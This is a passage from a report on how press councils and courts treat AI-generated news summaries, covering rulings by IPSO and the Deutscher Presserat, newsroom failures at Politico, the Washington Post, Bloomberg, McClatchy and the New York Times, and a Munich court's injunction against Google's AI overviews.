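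In effect, Fraser had to raise serious doubts and the Telegraph had to prove that it had made checks. The Presserat takes a similar approach. In decisions announced in *Rügen für Falschberichterstattung und Schleichwerbung* (2026), it reprimanded Bild.de and the Berlin newspaper BZ for reporting that Afghans on their way to Germany had missed a connecting flight because they were shopping. Their previous flight had been late, and a wheelchair that one of them needed was missing. Both said they had relied on official information but did not produce it when the council asked. At the same sittings, the council reprimanded a magazine for announcing the divorce of Prince Harry and Meghan, because the council could see no sign of any research.

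An outlet that publishes AI summaries without reading them would be in a weak position under this approach, because it could not say that anyone had checked the disputed text. It could point to tests of the tool before launch, or to a low error rate across thousands of summaries. No council has decided whether such evidence would count as taking care. IPSO's reasoning leaves room for the argument, because IPSO asks what steps a publisher took and does not prescribe them. But general tests would be a poor answer to a reader who asks why nobody checked the false sentence against the article.

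However, press councils do not demand perfection. In *Appeal No. 2267/2025* (2025), the Press Council of Ireland sided with the Irish Times because the council's own Ombudsman had set "the bar too high" in applying the code's first principle. The Presserat has milder measures than a reprimand. Of the 149 complaints it handled in June 2026, 18 led to public reprimands, 42 to statements of disapproval and 40 to notices, while it rejected 39 as unfounded. Most small errors in AI summaries would probably lead to a notice at worst.

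### Rulings on headlines, teasers and borrowed stories

The Presserat has reprimanded German newspapers for several of the faults that researchers find in AI summaries. It did not attribute any of these errors to AI, but its reasoning would apply equally to errors made by a model.

The Deutscher Presserat's *Presserat spricht weitere Rüge aus* (2026) describes a reprimand of Bild.de for a headline that left out a qualifier. The headline announced more than 100,000 acts of violence by Afghans, but the figure counted suspected cases. Although the article below made this clear, its accuracy did not excuse the headline.

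Another decision concerned a teaser, the short free text that invites readers into an article. According to the Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Berichte über Messerangriff von Aschaffenburg* (2025), the Bonn newspaper General-Anzeiger gave a crack user an unusual pseudonym. The article explained that the name was not real, but the teaser did not, and a man from the region who had that name objected. The Presserat ruled that the teaser should have included this explanation. A short text must therefore be fair to the people it names even if readers never open the article, which weakens the defence that anyone misled by a summary could have clicked through to the original.

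The Presserat also faulted Bild.de for a report on protests expected in Giessen, where the right-wing party AfD was refounding its youth organisation. The report attributed threats of rioting to the demonstrators in general, but the Presserat found that only some groups had called for violence. Browser summaries make a similar mistake when they attribute one person's claim to everyone quoted in the article.

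Presenting old news as current can also breach a press code. In December 2025 Berliner Zeitung's website reported that Ukraine had rejected a Christmas ceasefire offered by President Putin, but Russia had last made such an offer in 2023. The Presserat saw clear signs that the newspaper had reused an old article. A quotation from a Russian army spokesman was almost identical to one from 2023, except that a reference to 6 January was missing. Copilot's answer about a bird flu vaccine trial, which it took from a 2006 article, also presented old news as current, but it did not include a doctored quotation.

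An omission can also breach a press code. The Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026) includes a reprimand of Stern's website, which reported that US border officials had turned a Norwegian away over a meme of J. D. Vance. The officials had stated days earlier that they refused him entry because he had admitted taking drugs. Leaving this out breached section 2, though a sentence-by-sentence comparison with a one-sided source article might have found nothing wrong.

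Berliner Zeitung repeated the story about the Afghans' shopping trip, relying only on another outlet for the central claim, and left its article uncorrected even after that outlet had reported that the claim was false. The Presserat called this a serious breach of the duty of care. An AI summarizer usually relies only on other outlets' reports, so a provider held to this standard would need at least a way to notice when a source outlet withdraws a story.

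Under the German code, when an outlet issues a condensed preview of a forthcoming article, other outlets may pass it on if they name the source, and may generally trust that it is true. But they may not make cuts or additions that give essential parts a different slant or invite false conclusions that harm someone's legitimate interests. This guideline is the closest either code comes to a rule for summaries, and it makes whoever shortens a text responsible for not distorting it.

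### What councils say about AI

Press councils agree that publishers are responsible for what their software produces. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, Steigenberger, writing in early 2026 as IPSO's standards policy officer, set out its position that the Editors' Code applies whatever tools a publisher uses and that responsibility "always rests with the publisher". She includes "misleading attribution" among the inaccuracies that Clause 1 covers. The clause does not use that phrase, so her reading is useful support for treating misattribution as a breach in its own right.

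The Deutscher Presserat had reached the same position in September 2024. It amended the preamble to the German code so that responsibility for editorial content extends to artificially generated content (*Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich*, 2024). It saw no need for a duty to label AI text. Its spokesman, Manfred Protze, explained that who produced an article, or with what tools, makes no difference when the Presserat judges a complaint.

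Other councils go further and require or advise a human check. Impress (2025), a British press regulator separate from IPSO, issued a note on good practice in April 2025. The note is not binding, but it draws attention to a binding rule in the Impress Standards Code that a person must review any use of AI that leads to published journalism. InPublishing's *Impress launches new guidance* quotes Andrea Wills, chair of the Impress Code Committee, as saying that the committee put human review and transparency into the code before it wrote the note.

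The Press Council of South Africa's *Guidance note on Artificial Intelligence* asks that "human eyes and hands" check AI-generated material, but readers cannot base a complaint on the note. The Swiss Press Council's guidelines, adopted in January 2024 and included in its *AI in Journalism* (2026), require editors to review AI text before publication by the usual standards of truth, accuracy and reliability. Editors must also know, evaluate and name the sources behind the text, as they would for any other article.

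| Body | Must a person check AI text before publication? | Must the outlet label AI text? | Status of the rule or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPSO, UK | No specific rule; the publisher must take care | No specific rule | The Editors' Code binds members |
| Deutscher Presserat, Germany | No specific rule; the publisher must take care | No, though AI images need a label | The preamble is part of the code |
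| Impress, UK | Yes | Yes, in proportion to the significance of the AI content | The code binds members; the AI note does not |
| Swiss Press Council | Yes | It should | Guidelines that apply duties in the existing code |
| Press Council of South Africa | Yes | It should | Advice only; the existing code still applies |

In practice, the codes differ on summaries that nobody reads before publication. An outlet that publishes one breaches the Impress code even if every word is true. Under the British and German codes, the outlet has to explain itself only if something is wrong with the summary.

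Impress also suggests treating an AI tool like an unverified anonymous source. For serious allegations or controversial content, it suggests recording the date and time, the tool, the prompt and the person who approved the text. Such a record could help a publisher defend a complaint, and is the sort of evidence IPSO could not get from the Telegraph. Keeping one by hand for every summary would be tedious. Software could log the other details automatically, but a person would still have to genuinely approve the text.

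Few decisions yet involve AI. The clearest is the Presserat's reprimand of Business Insider's German site in March 2026. The site had published an AI-generated first-person account, under a woman's name, of how working from home with a small child had fulfilled her but made her lonely. The Presserat found serious breaches of the duties of truthfulness, care and correction. The editors had deleted the text, but evidently they also needed to tell readers that the author did not exist. Germany has no duty to label AI text, so the offence was presenting invented experience as a real person's life. An ordinary AI summary does not do this, though one that attributes invented words to a real person comes close.

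In June 2025 the Presserat reprimanded Kurier, a free weekly, for publishing a fake quotation attributed to a White House spokeswoman. Nothing in the Presserat's account suggests that a chatbot was involved. The quotation was already publicly known to be fake when the article appeared, so Kurier was at fault for not checking it, regardless of who or what had invented it.

In July 2025, the French journalism ethics council CDJM gave its first opinion on AI, about an image on the games site Jeuxvideo.com. *First opinion of the Council for Journalistic Ethics and Mediation* (Blocman, 2025) reports that the site had illustrated an article about punctuality with an AI-generated image of a furious Steve Jobs. The site added a label after the council contacted it, but the council still found a breach of accuracy because many readers might miss the label.

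No press council seems to have published a decision on an AI-generated news summary or headline by early December 2026, at least in English, German, French, Danish or Norwegian. One likely reason is that the companies that produce most of these summaries do not answer to any council.

### The Mangione alert as a newspaper headline

To see how the duties would work, suppose a newspaper belonging to IPSO had sent the alert "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" with a link to its own accurate report on the case. Suppose also that a model had written the alert and nobody at the newspaper had read it.

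The statement is false, and it is significant because many readers would conclude that a named man accused of murder was dead or badly injured. Nothing in the article supports the headline, and a complainant could show this by comparing the two.

The newspaper's only real defence would be that it took care. If a police spokesperson had wrongly announced that Mangione had shot himself, and an editor had confirmed it with a second official before sending the same four words, a council might well find that the newspaper had taken care, although the newspaper would still have to correct the report. If nobody at the newspaper read the alert before it was sent, the newspaper could describe only how it had chosen and tested the model. After the Telegraph ruling, that would probably not be enough for IPSO. Under the Impress code, the lack of human review would itself be a breach.

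The duty to separate fact from conjecture would add little, because the article contained no rumour for the model to present as fact.

Whether the alert breaks the rules on suicide is less clear. It is unlikely to breach Clause 5 of the Editors' Code, which requires care to avoid "excessive detail of the method used", because it names a method without describing it. The German guideline is broader and calls for restraint in naming people and describing the circumstances, so the Presserat might have more to object to.

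The newspaper would then owe its readers a correction, and where the correction had to appear would depend partly on where the false claim had appeared. When IPSO upheld part of a complaint against Press Gazette in 2026, it required a correction directly under the headline because the original claim had appeared prominently in the sub-headline. Here the false claim was the whole alert, so a second alert to the same phones would match its prominence, but a note at the bottom of a web page hardly would. In Germany the newspaper would have to correct the error as soon as it learned of it, without waiting for Mangione's lawyers or a reader to complain.

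A press council would very probably uphold this complaint without much difficulty. The real alert received no such ruling because of who published it.

### Whom the codes bind

The Editors' Code applies to publishers that have made what its preamble calls "a binding contractual commitment", and the German code applies to those that have undertaken to follow it. A press council can therefore rule on a summary that a member newspaper publishes, including one generated by a tool licensed from a technology company, but not on one that Apple or Google publishes.

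Members have little room to pass responsibility to others. In June 2026, the Presserat announced that it had held the editors of the local news site Lokalkompass fully responsible for a user's report, rejecting the site's argument that it was only a user contribution. The German code makes editors responsible from the outset for user posts they select or edit. For other user posts, they become responsible once they notice a breach or someone points it out. A newspaper that installs a summarizer on its own pages would struggle to claim this more lenient treatment, since it chose both the tool and the articles.

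British editors must apply the code to editorial material in their own publications, but this does not include alerts rewritten by a phone company such as Apple. If the newspaper's original alert was accurate, a complaint against the newspaper would probably fail, as it should, and the complainant would have no press council to turn to.

The same gap exists for summaries that are accurate but harmful. Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method*, reported that Google searches about the death of the brother of Caroline Flack, the former Love Island presenter, produced AI overviews that prominently displayed details of his suicide. A British newspaper that did this would risk a complaint under Clause 5 of the code. Google has no duty under the code, although its overview appears above links to newspapers that do.

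The case for extending the codes is that AI summary products choose news reports, condense them and present them to the public, all of which the codes regulate when a newspaper does it. A false accusation in a summary does much the same harm whoever wrote it. Apple and Google have both held back summaries of some news, so they can evidently tell when to be more cautious. Fair competition is another reason, since a newspaper pays for editors and complaints staff while a rival for the same readers does not.

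A provider can respond that it passes on other people's journalism, as a search engine does. In a report for Germany's media authorities, Oster and Busch consider, among other legal questions, whether an AI answer is the provider's own content or a way of conveying someone else's. For press ethics, the argument is fairly weak. No BBC report contained the sentence about Mangione, so Apple was not passing it on from anyone.

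The better objections are about whether press councils are suited to the job. Their authority depends on consent, and a law that forced companies to join would involve the state in a system that the press built to regulate itself. Much of the Editors' Code, including its rules on harassment and hidden cameras, is also irrelevant to a company that does no reporting, such as Apple.

Councils are also small and slow. IPSO took more than eight months to conclude Fraser's complaint, from 26 May 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Presserat's 149 complaints in June 2026 were already a heavy load, even though they concerned articles whose text does not change. If even a tiny share of the people who see a faulty AI overview complained, a council could not examine each text. It would have to judge the provider's testing and error rates instead, which its members, many of them journalists, are not specially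 trained to do.

These objections are stronger against making Apple and Google full members of a press council than against holding them to particular duties. A company can be required to match its summaries to their sources, and to tell readers about serious errors, even if it has no newsroom. The duty of care is harder to apply to them, because councils have understood it as a duty to check a particular text before publication, and the companies' products depend on skipping that check.

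## AI summaries published by newsrooms themselves

A newsroom that puts AI summaries on its own pages can check them for errors, a step that Apple's software omits, and press councils would hold the newsroom responsible for any mistake. It remains uncertain whether editors do check the summaries, and how many errors they catch when they do.

### From finished article to published summary

The usual newsroom summary is a short list of bullet points at the top of an article. At the Wall Street Journal it consists of three bullets called "Key Points", as Roush (2025), in *How the WSJ is using artificial intelligence*, describes. The work normally goes like this:

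1. A reporter writes the article and an editor approves it.
2. A model condenses the finished text.
3. An editor compares the summary with the article, then approves, rewrites or rejects it.
4. The newsroom publishes the summary, usually with a label.
5. If the article changes later, someone changes the summary to match.

Newsrooms differ most in whether an editor checks an AI summary before publication. The Wall Street Journal tells readers that an editor checked the summary. Bloomberg lets its journalists remove a summary before or after publication, but this is weaker than requiring their approval, because a summary that nobody has looked at can still be published. Politico and the Washington Post have both released AI products that skipped this check.

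Step 5 is easier to forget. Suppose an article reports in the morning that a minister is expected to resign, and an editor rewrites it at noon because the minister has refused. Unless someone also replaces the summary bullets, they will contradict the article, even though an editor properly approved both.

The newspaper chain McClatchy uses a more elaborate tool, the "content scaling agent", which runs on Anthropic's model Claude. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, a journalist gives it links to one or more McClatchy articles and picks up to five target audiences. The tool then writes a new version of 200 to 1,500 words, which a person is supposed to review. In April 2026 the Miami Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket chain that might retire the scales its customers weigh themselves on. Eight days later it published a 212-word "What to Know" version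 that linked to the original. Such a summary is a separate article, so an editor who corrects the original has to remember to check the summary too.

### Summaries that no editor read

Politico, a US political news site, published AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage, covering the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and that autumn's vice-presidential debate. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), a statement from the journalists' union, describes one summary that misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars. Politico removed the errors quietly, outside its normal corrections procedure.

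In March 2025 Politico added Report-Builder, which wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. The tool wrongly described *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still being law. It also invented causes for lobbying groups that did not exist.

The Politico union's contract, ratified in 2024, required 60 days' notice and negotiation before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to have human oversight and meet Politico's own ethical standards. The arbitrator rejected the company's narrow reading of "newsgathering". TokenRing's *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025) quotes him as finding it "difficult to imagine a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed to summarize and publish it. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling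 In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* reports that a deputy editor had argued that AI output need not meet the standards set for journalists.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that he found Politico had published the Live Summaries without human editing and had failed to correct them. He also found that Report-Builder's "glaring errors" would not have met newsroom standards. He accepted that AI was faster, but wrote that the tools "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" on accuracy and accountability.

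Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, but also insisted that "we must adapt quickly". *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) prints their statement in full. After months of further negotiation over the remedy, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and never to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

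The ruling interprets one contract at one company, and most of what the public knows about it comes from the side that won. The result is still unusually strong, because the union got both products withdrawn, whereas a press council can call for a correction or issue a reprimand. But the right to object belonged to Politico's staff, who needed 21 months from their first grievance, and readers misled by a Live Summary had no part in the process.

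Although the Washington Post's own tests had pointed to problems, in December 2025 the newspaper launched "Your Personal Podcast", an audio briefing that software writes and voices from the Post's reporting. Each listener chooses the topics, length and AI hosts, so an editor cannot approve one script for everybody. Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that within 48 hours staff had found mispronounced words and misattributed or invented quotations. Some briefings presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position, the same mistake that Gemini made when it listed the broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics.

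Before the launch, the Post ran three rounds of tests in which newsroom staff passed or failed whole scripts based on whether they were publishable. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that between 68% and 84% failed. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so the share with serious errors may have been lower. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the model's prompt were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended going ahead anyway, with a label saying that the tool was unfinished and could make mistakes.

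The head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wrote that a serious newspaper would pull the tool immediately. The Post replied that the podcast was in beta. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the newspaper would keep publishing it. According to OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025), in a note in the app, the Post told listeners to "verify information" against the source material. Someone listening in a car can't easily do this.

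IPSO does not regulate the Post, but a British newspaper that cited tests of its tool as proof that it had taken care would also have to show that it had acted on the results.

### Errors that got past the newsroom

Bloomberg began putting three-bullet AI summaries above its news stories in January 2025, first on the terminal, its data service for finance professionals. By the end of March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report excerpted in *Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries* (Price, 2025). One of the errors appeared on 26 March, when Bloomberg broke the news of President Trump's car tariffs. The article was right about when he would announce them, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs, the kind of detail many of Bloomberg's readers trade on.

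In its own search, The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed the summary after publication. A summary of an article about the sale of steel mills incorrectly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans. Bloomberg removed another, on tariffs, because it gave a start date without attribution. Bloomberg added notes to the articles saying it had removed the summaries, so returning readers could at least learn that something had been wrong.

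In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee, a McClatchy newspaper, used the content scaling agent to rework its reporting on sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that one sentence in the new version conflated the experiences of different women. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version before publication but missed the error.

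The Bee removed the line without publishing a correction. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, said that journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even by his account, the problem was attribution, the most common fault in browser summaries. Attribution errors are also hard to spot on a quick read, because the reporter may recognize every detail in the sentence when only the pairing of person and detail is wrong.

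The Daily Beast had a similar experience on a smaller scale when it tried using AI to write its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. It set up safeguards first, but an error still got through, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

### The Poilievre quotation

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times falsely quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling members who had defected to the governing Liberals "turncoats" who should resign their seats. The article attributed the quote to a speech in March. It ran on page A7 of the printed newspaper, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

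The reporter, the newspaper's Canada bureau chief, had used an AI tool to find his latest public remarks. A spokesperson told Cyca (2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*) that the tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations. The "turncoats" remark was the tool's summary of his views, presented as a transcript.

The day after publication, a reader called Iris used the social network Bluesky to ask the reporter about the quotation, which she said she could not find in Poilievre's March speeches. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later, and said the delay occurred because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. It replaced the quotation with a real and much milder one from an April speech. In the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the newspaper admits that the remark was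 an AI-generated summary and says the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned".

This error arose before step 1, during research for the article. The newspaper did not know it was publishing a summary, so it did not add a label to warn readers, and the editor who handled the article saw an ordinary quotation from a senior colleague. Comparing the text with its source would have meant watching the speech, and Iris had evidently done something close to that.

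Columbia Journalism Review describes another case, the newsletter of an experienced journalist, Vandermeersch, in which 15 of 53 posts contained quotations that AI or someone else had made up. He blamed AI summaries of reports he had been reading. A model that summarizes someone's views writes fluent sentences in roughly that person's voice, and putting quotation marks around one of them makes it a fabricated quotation.

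### What the policies promise

The New York Times already had a policy that any use of generative AI in the newsroom must begin with "factual information vetted by our journalists" and that editors must review the result. On a plain reading, the Poilievre quotation broke the first requirement, because the reporter went to the tool for information instead of starting from material she had vetted. Freelancers face a stricter rule, and in a memo of 12 May 2026 the newspaper reminded them not to submit anything that generative AI had written, modified or enhanced. It told Columbia Journalism Review that the timing had nothing to do with recent events.

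McClatchy has the most complete public policy on summaries. In *To our readers*, dated 1 April 2026 on the Miami Herald's site, the company promises that editors review AI summaries before publication. If AI has had a substantial impact on a story, a notice at the beginning and end must explain how. Newsrooms must correct AI errors as quickly as human ones and be open with readers about them. By that standard, the Sacramento Bee should have published a correction, unless Farmer is right that the sentence was only unclear.

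Bloomberg's stated practice is looser about approval, since it relies on journalists to remove bad summaries, but equally firm about disclosure, since it says it is transparent about its use of AI and about corrections. Wall Street Journal readers can click a "What's this?" button beside the bullets to learn that a tool wrote the summary and an editor checked it.

A company can change such a policy whenever it likes, so unions have tried to put the same promises into contracts. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that McClatchy, in talks with its newspapers' unions in the Pacific Northwest, crossed out a draft sentence requiring human direction and editorial review of all AI-generated content. The article also reports that the company declined to agree to a policy on correcting AI errors. McClatchy's public policy describes both duties as settled practice,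 though a company may have ordinary reasons to avoid contractual duties that it intends to meet anyway.

McClatchy's labels also vary, and according to TheWrap, the wording above an AI version depends on what the local union has been able to negotiate. The Miami Herald's label says that the story was "produced using AI based on original work by" the named reporter. At the Sacramento Bee, reporters have withheld their names, and the label credits an editor. CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) found more than 30 of the 40 journalists there protesting against the tool.

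One McClatchy executive told staff that a story might not need an AI label if a reporter had substantially reworked the draft. The EU's AI Act makes a comparable exception for text that a person has reviewed. In April 2026, McClatchy stopped automatically adding the disclaimer to one type of AI article, leaving reporters to insert it by hand, and removed its AI guidelines from the Herald's site.

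### The case for publishing them anyway

Bloomberg told its critics that 99% of its AI summaries met its editorial standards. Siegler notes in *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem* that Bloomberg publishes thousands of articles a day. Three dozen corrections in under three months seem very few compared with that number.

The two figures are harder to reconcile than they seem. If Bloomberg summarized only 1,000 articles a day and 1% of the summaries fell short, that would be ten a day, or more than 700 between the launch and the end of March. Journalists may have removed most of those before publication, and others may have had faults that were too small to correct or that nobody noticed. A count of corrections includes only the errors a newsroom found and admitted, so a low count can reflect good summaries or poor checking.

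Outlets also argue that readers want these products. A senior product executive at a rival of the Washington Post told Tani that personalization is among the features users request most. Craig Robertson of the Reuters Institute disagreed, saying he keeps finding in his research that people fear missing important stories if their news is personalized.

McClatchy's results are mixed too. Its AI versions have brought in promising traffic but less impressive subscriber numbers, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. Ordinary bullet-point summaries are probably more useful. WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg expands GenAI summary options on Terminal* reports that Bloomberg has expanded its own. Even the New York Times has been testing AI summaries on its search page with a small share of visitors, according to Tani (2026), in *New York Times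 tests out AI-generated search summaries*.

People also make mistakes when they condense a story in a hurry. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told staff that the content scaling agent was "faster and more accurate than doing it manually". She may be right about accuracy, but the reports of the meeting include no figures. A fair test would have editors and the model summarize the same articles, and a third person grade both sets without knowing which was which. None of these outlets appears to have published such a test.

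Cyca accepts that human journalism is full of errors and mentions a recent correction to a story she edited, which had repeated a wrong figure from a press release. But she argues that an invented quotation is a different kind of failure. Newspapers used to treat fabrication as grounds for dismissal, and some Washington Post staff said the podcast's errors would be grounds for dismissal too. Counting a made-up quotation and a wrong date as one error each hides that difference, as does an overall error rate like Bloomberg's.

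### How well human approval works

The products published without approval did worst. Politico's homepage ran summaries that broke its own style guide, and most of the Post's scripts failed when staff reviewed them. The Post's results suggest that an editor with the power to reject scripts would have stopped many of them. This is decent evidence that review catches errors, though it comes from two troubled products rather than a controlled comparison.

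Errors at the Sacramento Bee and the New York Times show how review fails. The Bee's reviewers knew the story well, but the sentence read plausibly. The Times reporter had a link to the video but relied on the text beside it. In both cases, someone was responsible for the words and could have checked them, but comparing a fluent text with its source takes much longer than the seconds needed to approve it. Columbia Journalism Review notes that McClatchy's reporters must now catch mistakes they would never have made themselves. If managers introduced the tool to get "more stories" and "more inventory", as another McClatchy executive told staff, they have a reason to keep that checking short.

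We don't know how often editors approve faulty summaries, because the public sees only the errors that got through. Bloomberg's 1% could come from a very good model with inattentive editors or a mediocre model with careful ones. If one summary in ten contained a made-up claim, as in the hand-checked sample of browser summaries, and editors caught nine out of ten of those, one summary in a hundred would still reach readers with a made-up claim.

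A newsroom could easily test how well its editors check AI summaries by planting known errors in a sample, especially swapped attributions, and counting how many the editors catch before publication. It could also record how many summaries editors reject or rewrite each week, since an editor who approves every one is probably not reading them. These records would give a press council better evidence than the newsroom's assurance that someone had checked the summaries.

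## Who is legally responsible when a technology company writes the summary

Press councils have no authority over Google or Apple, so someone harmed by one of these companies' summaries has to go to court if the company won't fix it. Judges then have to decide whether the company made the false statement itself or only passed on what others had published.

The law treats search engines very differently from publishers. Suppose a blog falsely accuses a builder of fraud. Under German law, a search engine that lists the blog does not have to check the accusation, and has to act only after the builder complains. A newspaper that prints the accusation as its own is responsible from the moment of publication. An AI overview resembles both, because it takes its material from other people's pages but presents it in new sentences, which sometimes add claims those pages don't make.

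### The Munich case

On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) prohibited Google from repeating several claims about a publishing house that had appeared in its AI overviews. The ruling is probably the most thorough so far on such summaries.

A publishing group with 12 imprints and an online shop, Verlagshaus24, brought the case with its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the GeraMond name. On 20 January 2026, a Google search for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche", the German for "scam", produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete suggested the word to anyone who typed the shop's name. A second search six days later gave a similar answer.

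Between them, the two overviews contained accusations that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, billed them after phone calls that never took place, demanded money customers had already paid, and changed names and web addresses to avoid detection. They also linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers.

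On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

The overview changed before the judgment. Newer versions included a note that readers should not confuse the publisher with the dubious firm "mentioned in a similar context". Google's system could therefore tell the two apart, though Google attributed the change to machine learning and not to anyone's decision on the complaint.

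Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information, and so had to act only once someone showed it an obvious violation. It said the publishers' notices had not done that. It also said users could see from the links beside the text that the content came from elsewhere, and its lawyers told the judges that users know not to trust AI text blindly. It presented critical customer reviews, some about subscriptions that people had paid for and not received. Finally, it argued that the disputed text had disappeared, so there was nothing left to prohibit.

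### Why the judges treated the overview as Google's own statement

German law allows the victim of an unlawful statement to seek an injunction against anyone who causes the harm, without proving fault. The law distinguishes between those who cause the harm directly and those who only contribute to it, and search engines usually belong to the second group. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled that a search engine has to act on a linked page only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is clear at first glance.

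The Munich judges put Google in the first group. The overview had its own wording and structure, with an opening verdict, a list of typical tricks and advice on what to do. More importantly, it tied the publishers to the other companies and accused them of frequently changing their names, claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges attributed the overview to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and only Google could influence the algorithms.

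They then found that the reasons for the 2018 rule did not apply to AI overviews. A search engine cannot easily investigate what strangers have written on their own sites, but Google can compare the text it generates with the source pages. People need search engines to find anything online, but they don't need AI overviews, because the list of links already does that job. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

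A 2013 Federal Court of Justice ruling on autocomplete was less favorable to the publishers. It treated Google's suggested search terms as Google's own content but required Google to check them only after a complaint. The Munich judges distinguished that case because autocomplete suggests questions, while an overview answers them. They thought it might be reasonable for the duty to check to begin with a complaint, but the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not made the comparison. The judges also refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

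The Munich judges answered Google's argument about links with a rule from newspaper law. Because some people read only the front page, German courts require a headline that makes sense by itself to be lawful by itself, even if the article corrects it. They apply the same rule to online teasers. The Munich judges extended it to AI overviews, which also make complete statements that a reader has no particular reason to check. They added that if users had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

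The judges noted that nothing in the overview suggested its content might be unreliable. Adding a warning would probably not protect a provider, however, because the judges also held that a speaker generally remains liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it.

Another reason was that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the linked sites, which had never made the accusations. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a company facing a plausible but false accusation would have no remedy.

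Free speech did not help Google much either. The judges treated the phrase about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law normally protects more strongly than a statement of fact. But they gave it little weight, partly because it rested on false facts and partly because an algorithm produced it and it expressed no person's conviction. A newspaper columnist who called the same shop dubious would have a stronger free speech defense.

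Google had the burden of proving that the damaging factual claims were true. Reviews by unknown customers were not enough, and Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. IPSO took a similar approach when it asked the Telegraph for evidence of its checks. Google could not defend itself by pointing to similar complaints that users had posted online, because it had turned them into its own statements.

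### Why a changed answer did not end the case

The point about changing text matters for every AI summarizer that generates its answers afresh. Under German law, a violation normally creates a presumption that it will happen again. The violator usually removes that presumption by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, which Google had not done. The judges accepted that the overviews varied and that the disputed versions were not currently appearing. But even by Google's own account, nobody could be sure the algorithms would not produce the claims again.

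A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that, after a fix, one search in a hundred still produced the false claim, independently each time. Someone who ran the search 100 times would see no error at all with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. A company could test its fix quite diligently and still miss the fault. With a newspaper's website, one look at the page settles whether the sentence has gone.

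Google had also objected that the publishers did not specify which search terms the ban should cover. The judges thought it was enough for the publishers to identify the statements and attach pictures of the overviews. This was sensible, since a victim cannot list every question that might produce the same accusation. German courts generally extend such bans to new wording with essentially the same meaning, so rephrasing the claim would probably not help Google. Each breach can cost up to €250,000.

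### The limits of the ruling

The publishers won only part of their case. The judges refused to ban the statement that they worked with a particular debt collection company, because the publishers had not shown it was false and it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The judges also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because neither overview contained it. Readers might have drawn that conclusion, but the judges would not ban a conclusion that the text did not force on them. A summary that misleads only by its emphasis could therefore be hard to challenge in the same way.

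These were also interim proceedings, which are meant to stop a harm quickly. The judges relied on documents and a sworn statement without holding a full trial, and they did not award damages, which normally require fault under German law. Google announced that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). There seems to have been no appeal decision by early December 2026. Appeals in interim proceedings end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on the question only if someone brought a full action.

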